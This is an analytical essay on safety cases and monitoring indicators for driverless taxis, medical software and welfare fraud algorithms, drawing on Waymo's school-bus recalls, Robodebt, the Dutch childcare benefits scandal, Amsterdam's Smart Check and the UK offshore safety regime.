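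To take an invented example, a company may track passenger ratings, but these are a safety performance indicator only if low ratings would cast doubt on a claim in the safety case. Each indicator needs a threshold, and the developer should decide in advance what to do when a reading crosses it.

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff answer taxis promptly | Share of requests that wait over 30 seconds | 5% in any five minutes | Stop new rides in that area |
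| Depots replace worn brake pads on schedule | Taxis overdue for a check | One | Take that taxi off the road |
| Unfamiliar encounters are rare | New kinds of encounter per 10,000 | 40 | Review the operating domain |

In the example of the invented hospital, the claim is that the brain-scan software detects more than 90% of bleeds, and in testing it detected 95%. A radiologist reads every scan, so the hospital can compare each final report with the software's flags. It reopens the case if the software missed ten or more of the last 100 bleeds. The chance of that many misses in 100 bleeds is about 3% if the software still detects 95%, and about 94% if detection has fallen to 85%.

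The hospital sees only about 22 bleeds a month, so collecting 100 takes four and a half months. For a faster indicator, it also tracks how many scans the software flags each day. The software normally flags 24, and staff investigate any day it flags 12 or fewer. If flags arrive independently, that would happen by chance about twice a year.

Suppose a scanner's manufacturer changes its image processing overnight, and the next day the software flags only nine scans. The duty manager switches the software off, as planned, and the queue returns to order of arrival. Engineers apply the new processing to the raw data from the 400 test scans, and the software finds only 330 bleeds, or 82.5%. The hospital reopens that part of the safety case. The developer retrains the software and tests it on fresh scans against the original 90% criterion, and a senior radiologist approves the restart. The hospital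 also starts checking the scanner's software version every day in case the manufacturer changes it again.

### Early signs and rising use

The fall in flags was an early sign, and the hospital could act on it before many patients had waited too long. Records of harm are more conclusive, but they come only after people have been harmed. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A car illegally passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is an early sign of a similar harm.

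Early signs become more frequent as a fleet grows, even if each car is as safe as before. Suppose a taxi illegally passes one in every 10,000 stopped school buses it meets, and meets two each school day. A fleet of 100 taxis would do this about once every 50 school days, and a fleet of 5,000 about once every school day. NHTSA used similar reasoning in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an inquiry on the basis of one media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought other incidents had likely occurred.

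A company should therefore set one threshold for the failure rate and another for the number of failures a week. A growing fleet could still make children safer overall if it replaces human drivers who pass buses more often, but the company would need a measured rate for human drivers to show this.

### What California now asks companies to report

Until 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California filed yearly counts of disengagements, which are instances when the autonomous mode switched off because of a fault or because safety required a person to take over. The California DMV concluded that the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. A company that told its test drivers to take over at the first doubt could appear less safe than a company that took less care.

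The California State Assembly describes the three reports that replaced them.

| Report | What counts | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely | Speed limit; minutes stopped; earlier attempts to move it; whether it blocked responders, disrupted an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks; whether other cars of the same make stopped too |
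| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at over 5 metres per second per second for half a second or more, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | Location; type of object that triggered the braking; loss of speed |
| System failure | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Each such takeover |

Companies must also report their total mileage, which supplies a denominator, and the DMV expects data monthly or quarterly.

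Hard braking is a useful early sign because 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. But only companies with testing permits have to report it, so the reports stop when a service moves to a deployment permit. The speed limit condition also excludes most residential streets, where the usual limit in California is 25 mph. The system failure report may have a gap too, because if a test driver takes over when working software has misjudged a pedestrian, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

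Police can now issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations by driverless cars. A company that receives a notice must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department largely depends on companies to forward the notices they receive.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a software release that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. The cars already had a feature to stop them blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

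Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around the front of a school bus near children getting off, which led to NHTSA's inquiry in October. Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were increasing and found the cause that month. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

Austin's school district counted five violations in the two weeks after Waymo's letter of 5 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo disagreed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not have it until 17 November.

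On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

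The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). School Transportation News reports that the district had counted 24 Waymo violations by the middle of that month.

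On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess the fix for school bus safety violations and find out what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

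Neither statement settles whether the fix worked. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so incidents had more time to accumulate afterwards. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. Waymo's record since March includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone catching the car.

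### What should close a corrective action?

The missing figure is the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA asked for it in December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with details of Waymo's tests, its software changes and the role of remote assistance. Those questions are a good basis for deciding when a corrective action is complete.

The developer should first run the old and new software through the same recorded encounters. The old version must fail, or the test has not reproduced the fault. The new version must pass those encounters and others that engineers did not use for the repair.

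That would resolve the software fault but might not remove the hazard. In the January incident, the car stopped correctly, but a person's mistake then sent it past the bus. A regulator should therefore keep the action open until there is evidence that cars remain stopped for school buses, whatever might make them move. For remote assistance, this could mean testing whether workers give the right answer from the images they receive, or preventing a worker's single "No" from overriding a detected stop arm.

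Evidence from the road should come next. If the acceptance criterion is fewer than one violation in 10,000 encounters, the 3/*n* formula requires 30,000 encounters without a violation. If each car met one stopped bus a day, 3,000 driverless cars would need ten school days, while 100 cars with safety drivers would need 300, well over a school year. The faster test exposes children to any remaining fault, so a sensible compromise is to start with safety drivers and add driverless cars in stages as violation-free encounters accumulate.

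The company should count violations from its cars' recordings instead of waiting for citations. An independent reviewer could check a sample against footage from school buses that have cameras. The reviewer should also check whether the repaired cars now obstruct buses or ambulances, since the original feature was meant to prevent that.

### Which changes reopen a case?

Companies testing driverless cars in California must apply to the DMV to change their operating parameters and support the application with test data. Approval starts a new two-year permit term. The application requirement lets the DMV examine a planned expansion, but an update to a prediction method may make a claim in the safety case false without changing the operating parameters.

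A broader rule is to reopen any part of the case whose claims, assumptions or evidence a change could affect. In practice, that would include:

- a new use, place, speed or type of weather
- new software or hardware, unless tests show that the relevant behaviour is unchanged
- new remote staff, procedures or suppliers
- a fleet larger than the one the case assumed
- a change outside the system, such as a new type of road sign
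- an indicator that crosses its threshold, or an incident that reveals an unlisted hazard.

Reviewing every update from the beginning would delay safety repairs as well as new features. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the methods in the plan.

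The developer of the brain-scan software could use such a plan to add new scanner models, testing the software on 400 bleeds from each model against the same 90% criterion. The plan would not let the software analyse children's scans or replace the radiologist's reading, because those changes would alter its intended use. The main risk is that the FDA approves the test method before anyone has seen the update, so if the method omits something important, every update under the plan can have the same gap. A plan for Waymo's August release would have prevented the violations only if its tests had included cars waiting behind school buses.

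### Safety cases that update themselves

Developers who release software every week may not have time to rewrite a safety case by hand. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a "living" safety case that the development software assembles automatically. Each safety claim comes with a measured value, the test conditions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact model tested. If the model changes, the fingerprint no longer matches, so nobody can accidentally use an old result to support a new version. An automatic check then allows or blocks the release.

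That would prevent a common mistake, but the check covers only listed properties. It can also hide a doubtful assumption. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the system gives the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. Suppose the scores mean that the models withstand 80% and 60% of attacks. If no attack defeats both models, and one wrong vote is enough to make the answer wrong, the pair withstands only 40%. A human reviewer might notice this, but Zhao's system replaces human approval with the automatic check.

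Live data can also produce more alerts than people will read. With 200 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, staff would receive an average of two false alarms a day and might start to dismiss all alerts. Computers can safely collect results and mark outdated evidence, but a named person should approve any change to a claim, a threshold or the reasoning that connects them.

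### Choosing a proportionate response

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company or regulator needs options between doing nothing and closing the service. California's DMV, for example, can limit a fleet's size, roads or hours, and can require a person on board. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem.

| Response | When it helps | Its limits |
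|---|---|---|
| Smaller fleet | Too many cars need the same staff or road space, as in the San Francisco blackout | Each remaining car is as likely to fail as before |
| Narrower operating domain | The fault occurs in known places, hours or weather | Nobody may know all the conditions that cause it |
| Human on board | A person can see the problem and act in time | A person may be too slow for a sudden fault, such as Pony.ai's shutdown |
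| Suspension | The danger is severe and unexplained, or the company's information is unreliable | Passengers lose the service, and the company stops gathering evidence on the road |

Cruise halved its fleet in August 2023. This could reduce how often its cars blocked streets, but it didn't change how a car behaved after hitting someone. Less than two months later, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her.

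For the school buses, the best response was to narrow the operating domain. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating for just over eight hours a day, which would have left almost 16 for other trips. Waymo could reasonably object that those hours include the busiest commuting times, and that its cars could still detect and avoid children while passing a bus. But it could have kept its cars off only the streets with school bus stops during those hours until it had evidence that the fix worked, which would have disrupted its service much less.

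Waymo did use temporary limits for two other faults. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes of its cars' mistakes around construction zones, according to an NHTSA recall report (2026). Before lifting its November freeway ban, the DMV could require Waymo to complete a set number of construction-zone encounters with safety drivers. The agency could then reopen one stretch of freeway at a time.

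## Can a safety case protect rights as well as lives?

When fraud-detection software wrongly flags a benefit claimant, the only trace may be a letter stopping their payments, whereas a driverless taxi's mistakes tend to leave a blocked street or a crash report. A safety case can still cover this software, but its author has to count wrongs done to people as harms and test legal protections as safeguards.

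| Harm | Example | Safeguard | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial | An honest claimant loses housing benefit | An appeal, with payments continuing until the decision | How long appeals take, and how many known errors they correct |
| Discrimination | Software flags migrants more often than others with similar records | Tests by group, before and after launch | The number of people wrongly flagged in each group |
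| Unlawful surveillance | An office collects bank records it has no legal power to use | Legal limits on data, and notice to claimants | An audit of the data the software actually receives |
| Loss of a fair hearing | A claimant cannot answer an accusation because nobody can explain the score | Written reasons, and a person with the power to change the result | Reviewers' decisions on cases with known errors |

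A safety case can count notice and appeal as safeguards only if, like a backup brake, they work in time and independently of whatever failed first. Notice is too late if it arrives after the payments stop, and an appeal is not independent if the officer who made the decision rereads the same score.

### Which schemes require an argument?

Of four well-known schemes for assessing AI systems, only the British one calls for a full argument, and it is voluntary. The two compulsory schemes, in the EU and Canada, rely on questionnaires.

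Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), prepared its guidance on explaining AI decisions with The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute. *Annexe 5* of the guidance recommends an assurance case, which has the same structure as a safety case but can have other goals, such as fairness. It might claim, for example, that the outcome a model predicts does not reflect existing discrimination. A benefits office that trained its software to predict where investigators will find fraud would have to explain why this is a fair substitute for predicting who commits fraud, since investigators find fraud only where they look. The guidance sets no thresholds, and the ICO is reviewing it after a change in the law.

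The Alan Turing Institute also drafted a scheme for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, submitted in 2021, combined an impact assessment with assurance. The Council later adopted a method called HUDERIA. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the method into four parts: an analysis of the risks in context, engagement with the people affected, an impact assessment and a mitigation plan. Users judge how serious, widespread, likely and reversible each harm is. They should avoid a harm if they can, otherwise reduce it, and treat compensation as the last resort. HUDERIA is good at finding harms, but it is not binding and does not require users to argue that their mitigation is enough.

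The EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from December 2027. The duty covers most high-risk uses of AI by public bodies and by companies providing public services, as well as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Article 27, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the organisation using the system to describe:

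- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks to those people
- how staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027. A benefits office could answer every question without showing that its safeguards work, because Article 27 requires descriptions rather than proof. The office must notify the regulator of the results but does not need approval.

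The wording in *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* also lets an organisation reuse parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work but could weaken the rights assessment. A research ethics note quoted in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) found that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights.

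Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage, places the system at one of four levels. If the safeguard score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score.

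In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a person had to make the final decision at level III ("high impact") but not at level II. Good answers about other safeguards could remove this requirement by lowering a system's score. For example, a system with 90 risk points would score 53%, which is level III, but 62 points for safeguards would lower its score to 45%, which is level II. Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

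A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm. But it has the opposite effect for risks, so a department that has never examined its data may appear safer than one that has.

At least one qualified expert must review any system at level II or above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the department's answers against evidence such as bias tests. This review is the closest the Canadian scheme comes to having someone challenge a safety case. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asked the government to make safety cases mandatory.

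### When most of the people flagged are innocent

A questionnaire can also miss a problem that only arithmetic reveals. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 commit fraud. Its software catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

The software flags 160 fraudsters and 490 innocent people, so 75% of the 650 people it flags are innocent. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 49 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraudsters.

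| Claim | What the figures show |
|---|---|
| The software is 95% accurate | True, but software that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate |
| A flag is a good enough reason to stop a payment | False, because three out of four flags are wrong |
| Innocent people are safe because a person checks every flag | Unproven; if reviewers judged 90% of cases correctly, 49 innocent people would still lose their benefits, along with 144 fraudsters |
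| Flags help investigators decide whom to ask for more information | Supported, because a flagged claimant is 12 times as likely to have committed fraud as one chosen at random |

The same software may therefore be acceptable for choosing whom to ask politely for a payslip but not for suspending payments. For even half of the software's flags to be right, the office would have to cut the rate of wrongful flags from 5% to about 1.6% without catching fewer fraudsters.

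### Why one model can look both fair and unfair

The office may also want to claim that the software treats two groups equally. Suppose each group has 5,000 claimants and the software has the same error rates for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 40 | 160 |
| Fraudsters flagged (80%) | 32 | 128 |
| Innocent people flagged (5%) | 248 | 242 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 35% |

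Innocent people are equally likely to be flagged in either group, but a flag is three times as likely to be correct in group B. To make 35% of flags in group A correct while still catching 80% of its fraudsters, the office could flag only about 60 of the group's innocent members, or 1.2%. Innocent people in group B would then be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

The same conflict arises with other numbers. If a share *p* of a group commits fraud, and the software flags a share *s* of those who do and a share *f* of those who don't, then the share of flags that are correct is *ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *s* and *f* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the share of correct flags also differs, unless the software never flags an innocent person.

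Amsterdam faced this choice when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that, among people whose applications did not need investigating, the first version flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones. But its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong (40% against 33%), so the two measures pointed to bias against different groups.

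Which measure matters more depends on what happens after someone is flagged. The burden on innocent people matters most if a flag leads to a home visit, but if officials treat the score as evidence of guilt, it should mean the same thing for everyone. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's members who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

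The fraud rates may also be wrong. If two groups commit fraud equally often but the office has investigated one four times as much, its records could show a fraud rate four times as high for that group. A safety case that relies on recorded fraud rates therefore has to explain how the office chose whom to investigate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and often ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. One of its tools was a model that scored applications for risk and used nationality as a factor. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model learned from experience without meaningful human oversight and flagged non-Dutch people more often. Some families lost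 their homes, and some parents divorced. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

By the end of 2025, officials had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation. Recognised victims had received €40,400 on average, according to a minister's letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, according to its answers to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

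The number of victims is uncertain. In a senate debate, a member said that more than 42,000 parents had been recognised as victims. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that an investigation by the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 parents who received compensation were not victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and help for the real victims took longer as a result. Compensation is a poor safeguard if a government later struggles to work out whom it harmed.

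A safety case would have needed a claim that the model treated people equally regardless of nationality, and the model's list of inputs would have shown that claim to be false. The case should also have covered what happened after the model flagged a family. The model did not set the repayment rules, so even with a perfectly fair model, innocent families would still have received ruinous bills, though the bills would have been spread more evenly across nationalities.

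Reading the list of inputs takes little effort, but offices do not always do it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the model's categories could have revealed its racial and gender bias before the city used it.

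### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm on a larger scale with simple arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the fortnightly income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the average as their income in every fortnight.

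Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Averaging their income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates A$13,000 in unreported income and issues a demand to repay benefits they were entitled to.

In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

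A safety case would have had to state the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. A tester could have disproved it with one casual worker's payslips. The case would also have had to claim that the debts were lawful. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead. Writing the claim down would have helped only if someone outside the programme could see that advice and stop the scheme.

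### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its model much more thoroughly. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which was explicitly gender or ethnic background. The city first ran it on past applications, so its flags had no consequences. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

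The city then changed how much each example counted in training. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for the other applications. Most of the bias against migrants disappeared. The Pulitzer Center reports that the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, thought promising early results had vindicated the approach.

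The improvement did not last when the city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. In November, the city announced that it would drop the project.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to the city council's concerns. That description is hard to accept given Lighthouse Reports' figures, since the city had wanted fewer investigations and less bias. A safety case would have specified in advance which groups and measures counted and what result would end the project.

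It would also have exposed a doubtful assumption about the training data. More than half of the training examples were labelled as deserving investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. For Dutch applicants, the first model's figures imply that it flagged 44% of the applications that deserved investigation and 26% of the rest, and that 60% of its flags were right. If only 7% of applications had deserved investigation, only about 11% of its flags would have been right at the same error rates. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could have reduced the excess flags, but would not have explained the new bias.

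The pilot subjected some people to needless investigations, but it lasted three months and the city acted on the results, whereas the Dutch tax authority and the Australian government continued using their systems for years.

### Testing a benefits office under strain

All three systems caused trouble in ordinary conditions. A safety case should also cover days when data or staff are missing. Canada's 2023 directive required continuity plans at levels III and IV in case the software was unavailable. But a benefits system can do more damage by running on bad data or without proper checks than by being unavailable. These tests are proposals for the invented office with 10,000 claimants.

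| Degraded condition | Test | Possible acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data feed | Remove one large employer's wage records from a copy of past claims | No payment stops because data are missing |
| Surge of applications | Double the number of claims without adding staff | Reviewers still correct at least 90% of planted errors |
| Appeals backlog | Simulate a year of appeals at the expected rate, then at twice that rate | Payments continue until someone decides the appeal |
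| Reviewers who approve everything | Plant cases with known answers among the real ones | Each reviewer corrects at least 90% of wrong flags |

Suppose a supermarket's wage file fails to arrive, and the software treats the gap as a sign of fraud. It flags all 300 honest claimants who work there, instead of the 15 it would normally flag. This raises the total number of claimants flagged from 650 to 935, and the share who are innocent from 75% to 83%. The office could prevent this by making the software distinguish "no wages" from "no data".

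A surge in applications increases the reviewers' workload and can also make each flag less reliable. If a factory closes and 10,000 more people apply, perhaps only 60 of them are fraudsters. At the same error rates, the software flags 545 of the newcomers, which nearly doubles the number of flags to check, and only 48 of those 545 flags, or 9%, are right.

The appeals test needs to run for months. If 200 people appeal each month and officials can decide only 150 cases a month, 600 people will be waiting after a year, and a new appellant will wait four months. Without payments during the wait, someone could lose their home before winning the appeal. In the Dutch compensation scheme, some people have waited more than two years for an answer to an objection, according to the debate in the Eerste Kamer.

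The office should not treat a low number of successful appeals as proof of accuracy. Suppose it penalises all 650 people flagged, and only 98 of the 490 innocent ones appeal. If all 98 win, the office can report that it overturned only 15% of its decisions, although 75% were wrong.

Automation bias may lead reviewers to approve every flag, which the base-rate calculation can help detect. A good reviewer should reject about three-quarters of the software's flags, so one who upholds 95% of them is probably not checking. Planted cases can test this directly, and a reviewer who corrects all 30 of 30 planted errors probably meets the 90% criterion. The test should also include genuine fraud, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

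### Are rights risks to be traded against benefits?

Some people would object to this whole approach because a risk assessment can accept harm to a few people if the benefits to others are large enough, and rights exist partly to prevent that trade-off. The office isn't entitled to cut off 490 innocent people, even if catching 160 fraudsters saves more money than those people lose.

The objection applies most clearly to schemes that add everything up. Canada's questionnaire gives at most 52 of its 169 risk points for the impact on people's rights, health, finances and surroundings. In principle, a system could score all 52 of these points and none elsewhere, and its total of 31% would put it at level II, "moderate impact". *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), the research ethics note that Rijo describes, avoids this problem by rating each right separately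 from low to very high, without numbers, so a good result for privacy cannot cancel out a bad one for equal treatment.

A safety case can go further by making some limits absolute. Its top-level claims might include "the office never uses nationality as a sign of fraud" and "no payment stops before the claimant has had a chance to reply". If either claim is false, the case fails, however much money the software saves. Absolute limits work best for the office's own actions. A claim that no innocent person will ever lose a benefit would fail for any system, even one run entirely by careful people, so the case needs to limit the measured rate of wrongful denials and give claimants a way to appeal.

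The other reply is to test lawfulness before weighing anything. Under HUDERIA, an organisation can stop at the first stage if a use is incompatible with human rights. The organisation also considers "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage. Robodebt shows that legal advice alone is not enough, so the safety case should include the advice and name the person who accepted it.

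Some rights must still be weighed against other interests. Under human rights law, a few rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute, but governments may limit others, including privacy, if the interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Habli and colleagues accept that trade-offs between ethical principles are often inevitable, and want the people affected or their representatives to understand and accept the reasons for them. A benefits office should first ask whether it may lawfully use bank records, then whether a less intrusive check would do, and only then whether the gain justifies the intrusion.

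### Who should define the harm?

An office that defines harm without consulting others is likely to notice that people have lost money before it notices that they are losing sleep. Claimants know what a home visit feels like, welfare advisers know which letters people fail to understand, and caseworkers know how little time they have to question a score. The office also needs lawyers and statisticians to tell it which promises are illegal or mathematically impossible.

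HUDERIA recommends involving people who face the greatest risk, are especially vulnerable or have little influence over the system. The explanatory text of the EU's AI Act suggests only that organisations "could" involve representatives of affected groups, and Article 27 does not require it.

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients. Before the pilot, the council raised concerns about bias and personal data and identified variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes.

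Consultation also has to cover trade-offs between groups. Amsterdam's model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the correction for nationality widened that gap. Migrants' representatives might have welcomed the correction and parents might have rejected it, so both groups should see the figures before the office chooses a fairness measure. If either group raises a defeater, the office should have to answer it publicly in the safety case before launch.

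## Do safety cases make systems safer?

Safety cases have led companies to fix hazards, but researchers cannot say how many accidents the cases have prevented. Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from British offshore oil and gas. The rules there covered every installation, so there was no comparison group, and other reforms after the Piper Alpha disaster took effect in the same years.

### The offshore record

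The most favourable figure is a 70% cut in the risk of death, which HSE calculated in 1995 from 13 safety cases with enough data to compare the risk before and after planned repairs. Expected deaths on those installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19. These figures were predictions by the operators and their contractors, not counts of deaths. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and the predicted risk on the other ten fell by roughly half.

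The starting figure also looks high. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so the same risk across the industry would have meant about 50 deaths a year, or a disaster the size of Piper Alpha every three or four years. British waters had seen only one such disaster. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the operators overestimated the initial risk. HSE expected many errors to cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, but that would happen only if they affected both figures equally. HSE also warned that other laws and commercial pressures had probably contributed to the improvement.

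The changes that followed HSE's questions are more convincing evidence. By March 1995, its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in British waters. HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations and formally refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. But many operators had to promise major improvements first, and the withdrawn rig shows that a weak case could fail without a formal refusal, so the lack of refusals doesn't necessarily mean HSE was lenient.

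Surveys for the same evaluation are less conclusive. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten others mainly credited Lord Cullen's report. Of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% felt more confident that someone was managing the risks. But almost a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, so their confidence is weak evidence of the documents' quality.

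In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp studied oil and gas leaks, which can lead to explosions like the one on Piper Alpha. After allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011. They saw this as a sign of companies' and the regulator's commitment to the safety case regime.

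Their results give only weak support to that explanation. The data start after the regulations came into force, so they cannot show whether leaks were already falling before then. When the researchers added oil prices to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Their year-by-year estimates show little change for the first decade, then a drop of about 40% by 2010. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which looks like a data problem. Better management may take years to reduce leaks, but a drop that comes ten years later could have many other causes.

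A later UK government review concluded that the regime was still the most effective way to control major offshore hazards. The review combined several research methods and had help from the industry's trade associations. Companies' support for safety cases is opinion, but it carries some weight because they pay for the safety cases and so have some reason to complain about them.

Evidence from other industries is no stronger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence base poor, although all three work on safety cases. The main study of effectiveness they found relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. They add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, and that it is more useful to compare safety cases with other uses of the same money. HSE estimated that the offshore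 industry had spent about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying with the regulations by the end of 1995. Nobody knows what stricter inspections or better equipment would have achieved for the same money.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling and exploded near Kandahar, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot-air duct next to a fuel tank. The danger came from design changes made decades earlier.

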